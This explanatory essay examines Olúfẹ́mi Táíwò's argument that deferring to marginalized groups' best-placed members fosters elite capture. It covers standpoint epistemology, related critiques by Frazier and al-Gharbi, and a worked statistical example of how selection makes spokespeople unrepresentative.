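# Elite capture of deference to marginalized standpoints

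## What is standpoint epistemology, and what does it mean to defer to the marginalized?

Standpoint epistemology (or standpoint theory) is a family of views about how a person's place in society affects what that person knows. Its best-known claim is that people disadvantaged by a social arrangement can often understand it better than those who benefit from it. The idea comes from Marxism, and feminist scholars reworked it from the 1970s on. A looser version now circulates well outside universities as practical advice to seek out the people most harmed by an injustice and defer to them about it.

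In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts standpoint epistemology but distrusts the advice to defer to the marginalized. He worries that audiences mostly end up taking the word of a group's best-placed members, which strengthens those members and leaves the rest unheard.

He boils the theory down to three claims:

1. Knowledge is socially situated.
2. Marginalized people have some advantages of position in gaining some kinds of knowledge.
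3. Research programs ought to reflect these facts.

Táíwò took the list from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* and softened it a little. The encyclopedia's third claim is that research, above all research on power, should *begin* with the lives of the marginalized. A criminologist could satisfy Táíwò's wording by adding some interviews with prisoners to a study she had already designed, but to satisfy the encyclopedia's, she would have to look at life in prison before she chose her question. The softer list is enough for Táíwò's purposes because he objects to what people do in the theory's name. He also credits the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright with a persuasive argument that all three claims follow from ordinary empiricism plus a minimally plausible account of how society affects what different groups look for and find.

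The word "some", used twice in the second claim, limits what it asserts. Being poor, for example, does not make anyone better at chemistry. According to *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025), most standpoint theorists limit the advantage to particular contexts and treat it as relative to another group's position.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, describes two ways disadvantage can teach people something. First, people who suffer from an arrangement have more evidence about it. Second, people who are vulnerable to something have a reason to watch for it, and this habit makes them better at spotting it. The encyclopedia borrows an illustration from the philosopher Terri Elliot, in which two people approach the same building. One sees an entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp.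 In a second illustration, Māori people in colonial New Zealand had to learn English to get by, while the colonists had no need to learn Māori, so the Māori gained some access to both worlds and the colonists stayed in their own.

These are reasons to expect an advantage in general, but they don't guarantee one for any particular person. Toole, following the philosopher Lidal Dror, grants that oppressed people can also absorb the ideology that justifies their position.

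### From Marx to Harding

Histories of standpoint epistemology usually start with Hegel, who argued that a slave could reach a free consciousness through struggle against the master and through physical work on the world. Marx, Engels and later Georg Lukács applied this idea to class, arguing that workers are better placed than owners to see that owners exploit them and how they do it.

Feminist readers noticed that Marx and Engels had built their theory on labor but overlooked the caring, cleaning and child-bearing that make all other labor possible, according to Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*. In 1974 the sociologist Dorothy Smith argued that sociology had drawn its concepts from men's lives, so women sociologists had to move between those concepts and a domestic world that the concepts largely left out. In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy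 Hartsock applied the Marxist argument directly to women. She argued that women are better placed than men to see that people, not nature, enforce the patriarchal order, because women are the ones punished for stepping out of their role.

Patricia Hill Collins then revised feminist theory much as feminists had revised Marx. She argued in 1986 that white women's closeness to power could distort their view of their own position, and that Black women were better placed to see it. She described Black women academics as "outsiders within", insiders by profession but outsiders by race and gender, who can compare the two perspectives. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding turned the idea into a general research method. She claimed that inquiry that starts from women's lives also gives a less partial and distorted account of men's lives and of the whole social order.

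This leads to a regress. Workers include women, whose position differs from men's, and women include Black women, whose position differs again. Tilton and Toole make the same point against Collins, arguing that her shared Black women's view passes over differences of sexuality, disability and class. If every difference in position affects knowledge, a group may have as many standpoints as it has members, but if theorists ignore the differences, they have to treat some members' experience as representative of everyone's.

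### Social location and standpoint

The standard solution is to separate two things that the early texts sometimes conflated. One is social location, a person's position in a social structure. Everyone has a social location, and it shapes what they are likely to notice and know. Milanovich gives the example of night-shift workers, who in both Seattle and Kansas City sleep during the day and find few coffee shops open at midnight. People who ride public transit have a different social location from people who drive.

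Neither of these groups is a demographic category, and Milanovich warns against treating them as if they were. Race and gender often correspond to social locations because the same structures help produce both, but the match is only approximate. Táíwò's objection depends on the fact that two people in the same demographic category can have learned quite different things from their lives.

In most versions of the theory, a standpoint is more than a location. Tilton and Toole adapt an example from the philosophers Pearlman and Williams, about a woman who gets around her city on a mobility scooter. She knows the layout of the city and which buildings she can get into, because she has had to find out. This knowledge comes with her location. If she then meets other disabled residents, they might work out together why they can't use so many entrances, including who wrote the building code, whom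 the architects had in mind, and why earlier complaints changed nothing. Only this critical, collective understanding would count as a standpoint.

According to the achievement thesis, people have to earn a standpoint through political or intellectual struggle against a dominant ideology. Harding contrasts a standpoint with a perspective, which anybody can have by opening their eyes. Toole compares earning a standpoint to training as an expert. The training is consciousness-raising, in which people examine how the prevailing ideas have shaped their understanding of their own lives. The thesis considerably weakens the regress argument, because women can construct a shared feminist standpoint out of different experiences.

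If a standpoint is achieved through struggle, it is also unclear why marginalization matters, or why a sufficiently diligent outsider could not achieve one too. Standpoint theorists disagree about this. Sharon Crasnow writes that marginalization is necessary but not sufficient for the privileged knowledge, while Maureen Linker says it is neither. Toole's solution is that marginalization is necessary for the advantages of a location, but neither necessary nor sufficient for the better knowledge that a standpoint gives. Theorists also disagree about what counts as achieving a standpoint. Milanovich lists consciousness-raising, political organizing, political education and critical self-reflection among the candidates. Bright would drop the thesis that standpoints are achieved, because he suspects that educated people will decide who has achieved one.

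Standpoint theorists generally agree that their theory does not imply that marginalized people automatically know better. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls the belief that it does a persistent misunderstanding. Deriving a rule of believing any member of a marginalized group from the theory therefore requires a further premise.

### What deference is

In ordinary speech, deference can mean little more than courtesy, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. Under the definition in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* (Matheson 2017), one person defers to another about a claim when she comes to believe it merely because she discovers that the other believes it. Covaci (2019), in a doctoral thesis on the subject, adds that the belief must continue to rest on that basis. If I believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend tells me so, and later see for myself how the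 reasons support that view, I no longer hold it by deference. Covaci also excludes cases where someone considers another person's advice or statement and then makes up her own mind.

When a speaker belongs to a marginalized group, listeners often treat that membership itself as the sign of expertise. Deferring to the marginalized therefore means accepting their judgment as one's own because of who they are, without weighing their reasons.

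Another case from Pearlman and Williams, which Tilton and Toole discuss at length, shows how deferring to a speaker differs from listening to them, including them, or giving their claim extra weight. A non-binary person tells someone who is not transgender or non-binary that marking gender-neutral bathrooms with mermaids and aliens does harm, even if the designers meant well. The hearer can listen, which only commits her to hearing the claim out. She can include the speaker by making sure that non-binary people have a continuing part in decisions about the signs. She can give the claim extra weight, moving further toward it than she would if a random passer-by had made it and asking why the speaker thinks so, though she may still disagree in the end. Or she can defer, which means accepting that the signs do harm, even if the speaker has offered no reasons, and treating the question as closed.

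People most often confuse the last two, giving extra weight and deferring. Toole explains extra weight with a familiar example about disagreement. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. How far each should shift depends on whether she considers the other her equal in evidence and competence. On some subjects, a marginalized speaker may be better placed than the hearer, because she has seen more or has learned to look harder. That gives the hearer a good reason to move toward her view, but a much weaker reason to stop inquiring. Tilton and Toole think that standpoint theory requires only inclusion and extra weight, while other philosophers think it also requires deference.

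People can also defer in what they do without changing what they believe. Covaci's example is a soldier who carries out her general's order because she trusts his expertise, but forms no opinion on whether the order is right. Of the deferential practices Táíwò lists, "giving offerings, passing the mic, believing", only the last is deference in Matheson's sense. The other two give people opportunities and attention, and someone can do both while privately doubting what those people say.

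### Pure and practical deference

Whether deference is reasonable depends a good deal on why the hearer cannot settle the matter herself. Usually the reason is practical. A driver believes her mechanic, and most people believe climate scientists about the climate, because they lack the time and energy to learn the subject, though nothing else prevents them from learning it.

Tilton and Toole contrast this with pure deference, a term they take from the philosopher Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). In pure deference, the hearer cannot, even in principle, learn the truth except by taking the word of others who have access to it. If marginalization is necessary for the relevant knowledge, then outsiders owe this kind of deference. For example, if only the victims of racism can know certain things about it, there is no point in telling outsiders to read more about those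 things.

Covaci and Matheson both use the term in a second sense. For them, deference is pure when hearer and speaker share all the relevant non-moral facts and the hearer still adopts the speaker's moral verdict. Someone who knows as much about factory farming as her friend does, and who defers to the friend's view that eating meat is wrong, defers purely in this sense even though she could think the question through herself. McGrath (2026), in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, objects that such a person cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. This objection applies even if nothing about the question is inaccessible to her.

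Both uses help sort what a marginalized speaker might say. Suppose the woman on the scooter reports that the town library has no step-free entrance. Anyone can go and look, so deference to her is practical and saves a trip. She might also describe what it is like to turn back from that door every week. If any knowledge is closed to people who have not lived it, this is a good candidate. Finally, she might say that the city should pay for ramps before it pays for more buses. Her experience bears on this, but it is a judgment about priorities, and a disabled neighbor who depends on the bus may disagree. It would be a mistake to defer to her about the city's spending because it was right to defer to her about the entrance.

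### From a theory to a rule of conduct

Elite capture occurs when a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda or resources. It can happen without a conspiracy, even when those members sincerely want to help the rest of the group.

A handful of slogans connect deference with standpoint theory. Táíwò quotes "listen to the most affected" and "centre the most marginalized", and the call to "pass the mic" is similar. They sound like the three claims turned into instructions, but Harding's method was for researchers deciding where to begin their questions, while the slogans are about whom anyone in a meeting, a newsroom or a seminar should defer to. On the achievement thesis, a standpoint belongs to people who have worked it out together, but an audience that wants to pass the mic needs an individual to pass it to, and will usually choose that person by race, gender or some other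 visible category.

A version of the same rule appears in popular culture, where it tends to rely on the idea of closed truths. Tilton and Toole cite a 2016 episode of *The Daily Show* in which the host, Trevor Noah, attacked Senator Marco Rubio's position on abortion. Noah said that men know nothing about what it is like to be women, and that he could not understand how any man thought he had the right to dictate to women what to do with their bodies. This argument would silence men who support abortion rights as well as those who oppose them.

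It is hard to say how widely people follow the rule. Táíwò, drawing on his own experience, describes the slogans as ubiquitous in many academic and activist circles. Tilton and Toole offer a couple of examples and hope readers will recognize the type. Neither text includes a survey or count.

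## What is Táíwò's objection to deference?

Táíwò's 2020 essay opens with Helen, a freelance journalist, offering him a story and her notes for it. She had dropped the story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a tenure-track professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, redlined neighborhood Helen had in mind (one where lenders refused mortgages because of who lived there). Neither of them had lived through what the story was about, but by the rules they both knew, his race still connected him to the story, so Helen ought to defer to him.

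Táíwò thinks the problem goes deeper than Helen asking the wrong Black writer. Many of the facts that made his life different from the lives Helen was imagining also led people to offer him things on behalf of those who lived such lives. If he had grown up in such a neighborhood, he writes, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone at all. Even if Helen had been more careful, she would have had the same difficulty with the next writer she happened to know.

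### The argument step by step

Táíwò doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. What people decide in a few rooms (newsrooms, conference rooms, bargaining tables, the White House Situation Room) has an outsize effect on everyone else.
2. People usually get into those rooms thanks to earlier advantages, and the members of a marginalized group whom an injustice hurts most are the least likely to have had them.
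3. The members who get in therefore differ systematically from the members who don't, and may not be representative of them.
4. Under a rule of deference, people in the room give authority and attention to whoever there best fits the marginalized category, whatever that person knows or has lived through.
5. So authority and attention go to the group's better-placed members.
6. Nobody is entitled to presume that those members' interests match the interests of the whole group.
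7. Therefore deference, as a default, strengthens a group's elite and can work against the group.

Táíwò supports the fourth premise from his own experience. When people say they need to listen to the most affected, he finds that they mean someone already in the room, not people in refugee camps they could video call or homeless people they could work with. The person in the room then becomes a spokesperson, meaning anyone an audience treats as speaking for a group, whether or not the group chose them.

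The argument is weakest between the sixth step and the conclusion. If nobody may presume that a spokesperson's interests match the group's, nobody may presume that they clash either. Táíwò says in one place that deference "can" work against marginalized groups, and in another that the usual forms of it "only reliably serve" elite capture. The premises support the first claim, but the second depends on how far the spokespeople of actual groups differ from the other members, and Táíwò doesn't collect evidence on that in the essay.

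### How Táíwò came to be on the phone

A selection filter is any process that decides which members of a group get a hearing. Táíwò illustrates the idea with his own family. For most of the twentieth century, American quotas kept legal immigration with a path to citizenship almost entirely for Europeans. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 opened it to others, with a preference for skilled workers. His parents qualified, which explains much of his early advantage in money and class. The same preference helps explain why the Nigerian diaspora that raised him was so educated. That education helps explain how he got into the selective classes at his high school, which in turn helps explain how he got to university.

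Nigerian-Americans are one of the most successful immigrant groups in the United States. By Táíwò's figures, about 112,000 of them hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day, more than 700 for each Nigerian-American with an advanced degree.

No one picked Táíwò to speak for Black Americans in redlined neighborhoods. Immigration law favored skilled labor and the high school sorted its students, each for its own reasons, but each filter selected only from people who had passed the previous one, so the differences added up. Helen's rule of deference came last and carried over any distortions the earlier steps had produced.

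Sometimes the injustice being discussed is itself the filter. Prisoners cannot attend a campus seminar about freedom because the state has locked them up, so the seminar is short of the people who know most directly what losing one's freedom is like. This is worse than losing participants at random, which would still leave a fair sample of the group.

Táíwò also wrote that 44 percent of the world's population was offline, but that figure is old. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, now estimates that 24 percent, or about 2 billion people, don't use the internet. Access still depends heavily on wealth. In high-income countries 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income ones, so a person in a low-income country is roughly ten times as likely to be offline. The update does little harm to his argument, because internet access alone doesn't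 get anyone into a newsroom.

### Whom deference harms

Táíwò argues that people outside the room lose out because somebody else gets attention in their name. He complains that conversations about justice have shifted from health care, working conditions and physical safety to who gets attention and who gets to speak. One of his examples is the proposal to read fewer white men and more people of color. Adopting it may well improve a seminar, and it gives the newly assigned authors more readers, but it doesn't raise the pay of the person who cleans the seminar room.

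Táíwò thinks that when a few writers and scholars from a marginalized group gain jobs and prestige, the benefits probably won't reach conference cleaners or people in the slums of the Global South's largest cities. He calls the hope that they will "racial Reaganomics", after President Ronald Reagan's policy of cutting taxes for top earners in the belief that everyone else would benefit too.

The objection contains two claims. The first is that attention rarely turns into money, safety or power for the rest of the group. The second is that attention to spokespeople displaces efforts to change the system that marginalizes the group. Displacement is harder to show, because it requires that people would have put more effort into material change if they had paid less attention to the spokespeople. Táíwò says only that it could happen, and he accepts that an elite's gains can be compatible with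 social progress. For example, a columnist hired because a newspaper wanted a Black voice might use her column to campaign for cleaners' wages. The essay has no data on how often people in her position do this.

Táíwò thinks deference also harms the people who defer, because it gives them an excuse to avoid responsibility. When Helen gave up her story, she also gave up the job of finding out what had happened to the people in it, which she could have done by talking to them. Táíwò says the habit can "supercharge moral cowardice", because people who ought to share responsibility for an injustice hand it to a few individuals, or to heroes from an idealized past. Those individuals may see a particular matter more clearly, but he insists their overall outlook is no less limited by history than anyone else's.

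Táíwò has two worries about how deference affects the people who receive it. The first comes from the writer Sarah Schulman, who observed in *Conflict Is Not Abuse* that trauma and a sense of superiority can lead to similar behavior, such as overstating harm and treating other people's independence as a threat. A community that defers to its traumatized members may encourage this behavior when it ought to restrain it. The second is that deference burdens people who have suffered with the expectation that their suffering lets them supply political wisdom. Táíwò accepts that oppression can teach people something, especially when they work through it together in consciousness-raising, but he thinks it probably damages them more often. "Oppression is not a prep school," he writes. He also cites the Indigenous historian Nick Estes, who argues that trauma politics defines a whole people by their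 injuries and leaves out what they hope for.

The harms to those who defer and those who receive deference don't depend on elite capture. Suppose Helen had found a writer who did grow up in the neighborhood. The complaint about unrepresentative spokespeople would be much weaker, but Helen would still have handed over her share of the work, and the writer would still be doing it alone. Táíwò (2020) makes the same division in *Being-in-the-Room*, the abstract of a talk he gave that October. He lists elite capture as the political consequence of deference, then adds others that he finds "morally corrosive". These moral complaints would apply even if spokespeople were chosen perfectly, but they also have less support. Táíwò says that when he writes about trauma he is offering conviction more than argument, and a reader whose own suffering taught her a great deal has little reason to be persuaded.

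### What Táíwò concedes

Táíwò says that deference is a good idea in many cases. It often improves on what people did before, and the person deferred to may well be better placed to know than anyone else present. He allows that deferring may be the best option if nobody can change who is in the room or what power they hold there.

Táíwò objects to treating those facts as fixed. An editor who has to assign a story by Friday cannot reform schools and immigration law by then, so it might be sensible for her to defer to the one Black writer on her staff. Deference could still be a bad policy for the newspaper over ten years. He proposes constructive politics instead, in which people build new rooms that are accountable to those now outside, as residents of Flint, Michigan, did when they joined with scientists to test their own water. With Helen, he made the more modest proposal that they write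 a piece together. This kept her from giving up her part of the work, but it did not bring anyone from a redlined neighborhood into the conversation.

Táíwò believes many people who defer are like Helen, who meant well and trusted those around her to know what good intentions required. He also sees some truth in the cynical explanations, that some people want only the appearance of change or use deference to distract from their own power, but the numbered argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

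The last concession is that deference can correct a lack of respect. A person can belong to the elite of her group and still have the lowest status in every room she enters. If colleagues routinely talk over a Black professor, deference gives her the attention and respect she was owed anyway, even on subjects where she knows no more than they do. Táíwò thinks this explains much of deference's appeal. Anyone who wants to end the practice should therefore have another way to stop colleagues from talking over her.

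### What the 2022 book adds

Táíwò revised the essay into the third chapter of a short book, *Elite Capture* (2022), and built a more general theory around it. A reviewer in *Australian Book Review* considered that chapter the most compelling part of the book.

The book widens the definition of elite capture to cover any case in which a well-placed minority uses resources or institutions that might have served everyone for its own narrower purposes. The larger group no longer has to share an identity, and could be a village, a trade union or a whole country. On this definition, an elite can capture knowledge, attention and values as well as money and political power. *Identity Politics and Elite Capture* (Táíwò, 2020), an earlier essay that also fed into the book, traces the term to research on developing countries, where better-off people tended to get control of foreign aid meant for everyone.

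Táíwò follows the political scientist Jo Freeman in defining an elite as a small group with power over a larger group to which it belongs, usually without direct responsibility to that larger group. Elite status is therefore a relationship rather than a fixed trait. Táíwò belongs to an elite relative to the people in Helen's story, but might still be the most junior person at a faculty meeting.

The book also calls the practice deference politics. Rampant (2022) quotes the book's description of it as an etiquette under which people should pass "attention, resources, and initiative" to those they perceive as more marginalized than themselves. Handing over initiative goes further than believing a speaker or passing her the microphone, because she then decides what the group does next.

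*Identity Politics and Elite Capture* also gives a reason to expect interests to diverge, which the numbered argument lacks. Táíwò argues that a group's elite faces a simpler version of the group's oppression. Working-class Black Americans face both racial insults and economic problems that public health care might ease, while richer Black Americans are comfortable enough to concentrate on status. If the richer members run the group, its agenda shrinks to the concerns they share with the other members. Following the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, he gives the example of the Congressional Black Caucus, which cosponsored the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. The act created mandatory minimum sentences and put $1.7 billion into the drug war while welfare programs were losing funding. Caucus members could show that they were acting on crack cocaine, but working-class Black Americans now had to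 deal with the police as well as the drug.

A group's elite differs from its other members, so it is plausible that their interests diverge. Táíwò goes further and says that the elite is typically the part of the group whose interests overlap least with those of the whole. That doesn't follow from the elite being different. A Black professor and a Black cleaner both gain from a law against housing discrimination, and the professor may have more time to lobby for it.

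Táíwò also argues that people can conform without believing what they say. In the fable of the emperor with no clothes, a merchant who praises the outfit need not believe in it, because he only has to know what is good for him. By the same reasoning, a whole meeting could defer to a speaker whom nobody there believed. Táíwò concludes that explanations in terms of belief can mislead, but The Raven's *Power to the People*, a philosopher's review of the book, replies that the merchant must at least believe that he would suffer for being honest. The reply seems right, though deference could still be insincere, since the merchant can believe this without believing in the clothes.

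UnHerd objects to the wider definition because if elite capture arises wherever some people have more influence than others, and ends only when all hierarchies do, it will never end. Táíwò agrees that elite capture is everywhere, and uses this to defend identity politics against critics who treat capture as a problem peculiar to it. But the same point weakens his case against deference, because if elites tend to capture everything, they will tend to capture the alternatives too. He needs to show that deference is easier to capture than whatever would replace it.

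### The Combahee River Collective

Táíwò's defense of identity politics goes back to the Combahee River Collective, the group of Black feminists in Boston that popularized the phrase. The collective began meeting in 1974 and issued a statement in April 1977. Many of its members had worked in the civil rights movement, in Black nationalist groups or on the edges of the white left, and had come away disillusioned. The collective had also broken with the National Black Feminist Organization, partly over what it called the organization's "bourgeois-feminist stance".

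The Black feminists of the Combahee River Collective used "identity politics" to mean that the most radical politics would come from working to end their own oppression, as opposed to somebody else's. They did not ask anyone to defer to them. They wrote, "We reject pedestals, queenhood, and walking ten paces behind." They declared solidarity with progressive Black men, called themselves socialists, and worked on abortion rights, sterilization abuse and health care, often alongside other groups. Táíwò reads this as a response to elite capture. The women had seen other people's organizations push their priorities aside, so they set their own agenda, which let them join coalitions without becoming tokens.

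The Collective's members also argued that freeing Black women would require destroying every system of oppression, so everyone else would have to be free too. They expected gains to spread upward from the people at the bottom, not downward from the top as in racial Reaganomics.

The Washington Examiner's *Is wokeness just for the elite?* disputes the history, arguing that elites could only have captured identity politics if it began outside the elite, but the Collective consisted mainly of college-educated writers and academics. Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* (2022) also raises the possibility, from the left, that identity politics belonged to elites all along. The Collective's statement gives these critics some support, since its members acknowledge that tokenism in education and employment had given "a handful of us" useful tools, and that some members were for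 the moment "doubly desirable tokens" in white-collar jobs.

On Freeman's definition, they could be an elite among Black women and outsiders in the wider women's movement at the same time. The objection weakens the story in which elites took identity politics away from ordinary people, but Táíwò's defense doesn't depend on it. He needs an example of identity politics that doesn't consist of deference, and the statement is one whether or not its writers had been to college.

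### Between Frazier and al-Gharbi

Táíwò's main predecessor is the sociologist E. Franklin Frazier. In *Black Bourgeoisie*, Frazier (1957) accused the Black middle class in the United States of living in a "world of make-believe". His chief example was the plan to escape white domination by building a separate Black economy. As Táíwò recounts, the 115 people at the first meeting of the National Negro Business League in 1900 had a combined net worth under $1 million. By the mid-1950s, all eleven Black-owned banks together held less capital than the average local bank in a smaller white city.

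Frazier thought the plan survived because it suited the people who promoted it. Business owners hoped for a monopoly over Black customers, and salaried professionals hoped that white-owned marketing firms would hire them for their presumed knowledge of Black buyers. Táíwò was in much the same position on the phone with Helen, an outsider who offered him something because of what she assumed he knew about the rest of his group. Frazier made a similar complaint about the Black press. One newspaper celebrated when a local branch of the American Medical Association elected a Black doctor as president, even though the doctor had opposed a national health program.

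Frazier explained this by both class interest and psychology. He argued that white society had shut middle-class Black people out and left them with an inferiority complex, and that they compensated with status games copied from the white elite. He also saw a decline. In B.U. Bridge's (2002) summary of the book, an older Black middle class that emerged after the Civil War had kept strong community values, and only later became complacent and insular. Táíwò's explanation relies on neither the inferiority complex nor the decline. In his account, a modest professor with an excellent character would still get Helen's offer, because the filters had already put him within her reach. Táíwò also thinks Frazier "surely overstates" how ruthlessly the Black bourgeoisie exploited the Black masses when he claims that they matched white people in this.

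The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi starts from a different elite. In *We Have Never Been Woke* (2024), he writes about "symbolic capitalists", professionals in education, media, nonprofits and similar fields who work mainly with words, ideas, images and data. They are very likely to see themselves as allies of antiracist, feminist and LGBTQ causes. In his summary in *Books by Musa al-Gharbi*, he describes them as using the language of social justice to compete with one another for power, status and resources, often at the expense of the disadvantaged. According to City Journal, he regards competition for status as close to zero-sum. A reading summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *We Have Never Been Woke, by Musa al-Gharbi*, reports that the fifth chapter treats victimhood and identity as a currency of prestige, called "totemic capital".

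Al-Gharbi's explanation relies mainly on competition among professionals, while Táíwò's needs only the filters and a well-meant norm. Evidence that people are sincere doesn't favor either explanation, because al-Gharbi also accepts that they are. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, he calls his symbolic capitalists' commitment to justice sincere and says that it gives their behavior an unearned air of morality. Helen is harder for him to explain, because she offered to give up paid work. He would have to say that the offer gained her standing among her peers, and nothing in Táíwò's account suggests that it did.

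The three explanations also point to different remedies. If Frazier was right, a Black middle class that was secure and no longer excluded would have less need of make-believe. In the preface to the 1962 edition, he said that if he wrote the book again he would have to consider the participants in the sit-ins against segregation. Táíwò would change the filters so that the people most affected could get into the room. On al-Gharbi's account that might achieve much less, because the newcomers would join the same competition for status and have good reason to use their origins to win it.

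## How does selection make spokespeople unrepresentative?

Frazier, Táíwò and al-Gharbi all think that the members of a group who get a hearing differ from those who don't. Their explanations don't establish how large the difference must be before it misleads an audience. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the size of the difference matters.

Suppose a marginalized group has 10,000 members, a tenth of whom are better off than the rest. Each better-off member has a 20% chance of reaching a position where outsiders listen to her, such as a professorship or a board seat. Every other member has a 0.5% chance. The two classes also disagree about some policy.

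| | Better off | Worse off | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a hearing | 20% | 0.5% | 2.45% |
| Members heard | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| Support for the policy | 30% | 70% | 66% |

So 200 of the 245 members who are heard (82%) come from the better-off tenth. About 60 of those 200 and 32 of the 45 worse-off members support the policy, and together they make up 37% of those heard. An outsider who asked all 245 and went with the majority would conclude that the group opposes a policy it supports by about two to one.

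The error is the product of two gaps. Better-off people make up 82% of heard members but 10% of the group, a gap of 72 points. Their support for the policy is 40 points lower than that of worse-off members. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.40 gives about 0.29, which matches the 29-point difference between support in the whole group (66%) and support among heard members (37%).

### Hearing more people

Listening to more people doesn't correct the bias if they are selected in the same way. Suppose the group had 100,000 members, with the same mix of classes and the same chances of being heard. Outsiders would then hear 2,450 people, ten times as many, but 2,000 of them would be better off and support among them would still be 37%. A pollster's usual margin of error would fall from about 6 points to 2, so the audience would be more confident in the same wrong estimate.

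Statisticians call this the big data paradox, and *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents a case of it. The paper compares three surveys' estimates of how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. By mid-May 2021, a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses per round was off by about 4 points. Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. Being small doesn't make a survey reliable, though, and two of the three other small surveys that the researchers checked were also inaccurate.

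Bradley and colleagues use a formula that splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people heard, σ measures how much people in the population differ from one another, and ρ is the correlation between getting a hearing and supporting the policy. In the invented example, the formula gives −0.096 × 6.3 × 0.47, or about −29 points. A correlation this weak is easy to miss, yet it makes both the 245 heard members and the 2,450 about as informative as three members picked at random, judged by expected squared error.

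*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that this correlation leaves out errors that don't come from sampling, and that no single number can measure whether a survey suits every purpose. A biased survey might still track trends, for example, which seems right in principle. If support fell by 20 points in both classes, it would also fall by 20 points among the 245, so an audience could learn about the change from them even though their level of support is unrepresentative. But this works only if the bias stays constant, and Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

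### Reweighting and its limit

An audience that knows about the filter could try reweighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented subgroups more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Worse-off members were 40 times less likely to get a hearing, so each of the 45 would count 40 times as much as each of the 200. If the 45 resemble the worse-off members whom nobody heard, this works:

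0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 70% = 66%

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it now depends almost entirely on 45 people. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 245 answers give only about as much precision as 55 equally weighted ones.

The more serious problem is that the 45 are one in 200 of their class. Perhaps they won scholarships, or an employer promoted them because he liked their opinions. Suppose that only 50% of them support the policy, while support in their class as a whole is still 70%. Reweighting then gives:

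0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 50% = 48%

This is better than the raw figure of 34%, but it still makes a large majority look like a minority. The audience couldn't detect the mistake from the 245 answers. They could add more categories, such as age or region, but that only helps if the people heard in each category resemble those who weren't.

Real surveys have the same limit. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey by race and education but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The organizers had matched respondents to a target sample of US adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but the survey still under-represented Trump voters before any further weighting. For estimating Trump's vote,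 the 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as accurate as a random sample of about 19 people, and no state's sample was equivalent to a random sample of more than 22.

Chooi cut the typical error in state-level estimates of Trump's vote from 13 points to 5 by assuming that the bias was the same size as in 2016. But he could measure the 2016 bias only because an election had shown how people voted. Someone listening to a marginalized group's spokespeople rarely has a comparable count of what all its members think.

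### When selection does no harm

Because the error is a product, it disappears if either gap is zero. If 66% of each class supports the policy, then 66% of heard members support it too, however unequal the classes' chances of being heard. The error is also much smaller when those chances are closer to equal. If worse-off members had a 10% chance of being heard, outsiders would hear 1,100 people, 63% of whom would support the policy.

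The same spokespeople can therefore be a good guide on one question and a bad one on another. Better-off and worse-off members might agree almost completely about a law against housing discrimination but disagree about whether the city should spend its money on bus fares or university scholarships. We can't tell which kind of question we face just from knowing that 82% of the members who are heard are better off.

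Even a badly biased answer can be more accurate than what the audience would otherwise have believed. If outsiders would have guessed that 20% of the group supports the policy, they would have been off by 46 points, and deferring to the heard members reduces the error to 29. This fits Táíwò's concession that deference often improves on what people did before. But if outsiders would have guessed 50%, they would have been off by only 16 points, and deference makes them worse informed. A better estimate may also change nothing in practice, since outsiders who move from 20% to 37% still think that most of the group is against the policy.

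For selection to mislead an audience about a group, then, three conditions have to hold:

- Some members are much likelier than others to get a hearing.
- The members who get one tend to hold different views, or know different things, from those who don't.
- The audience doesn't correct for this.

Táíwò's account of American immigration law is mainly relevant to the first condition. The second has to be checked separately for each group and question.

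*Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs* (Brundage, Little and You, 2024) describes an experiment that provides some evidence on the third condition. Participants estimated the average of some random numbers but sometimes saw only those above the average, or only those below it. They earned money for accuracy, yet about half essentially reported the average of the numbers they had seen.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested whether a warning helps people allow for selection. Each participant had to guess whether 10, 40 or 60 of the 100 balls in an urn were red, with each number equally likely. Over ten rounds, a computer drew five balls at a time, showed the participant every red one, and hid about nine in ten of the blue ones. Participants who knew this rule guessed 60 red balls 31% of the time, close to the correct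 third. Those who knew only that they weren't seeing every draw guessed 60 in 53% of cases, hardly better than the 57% among those who had no warning. Participants grew more confident over the rounds, even when they saw almost only red balls and knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

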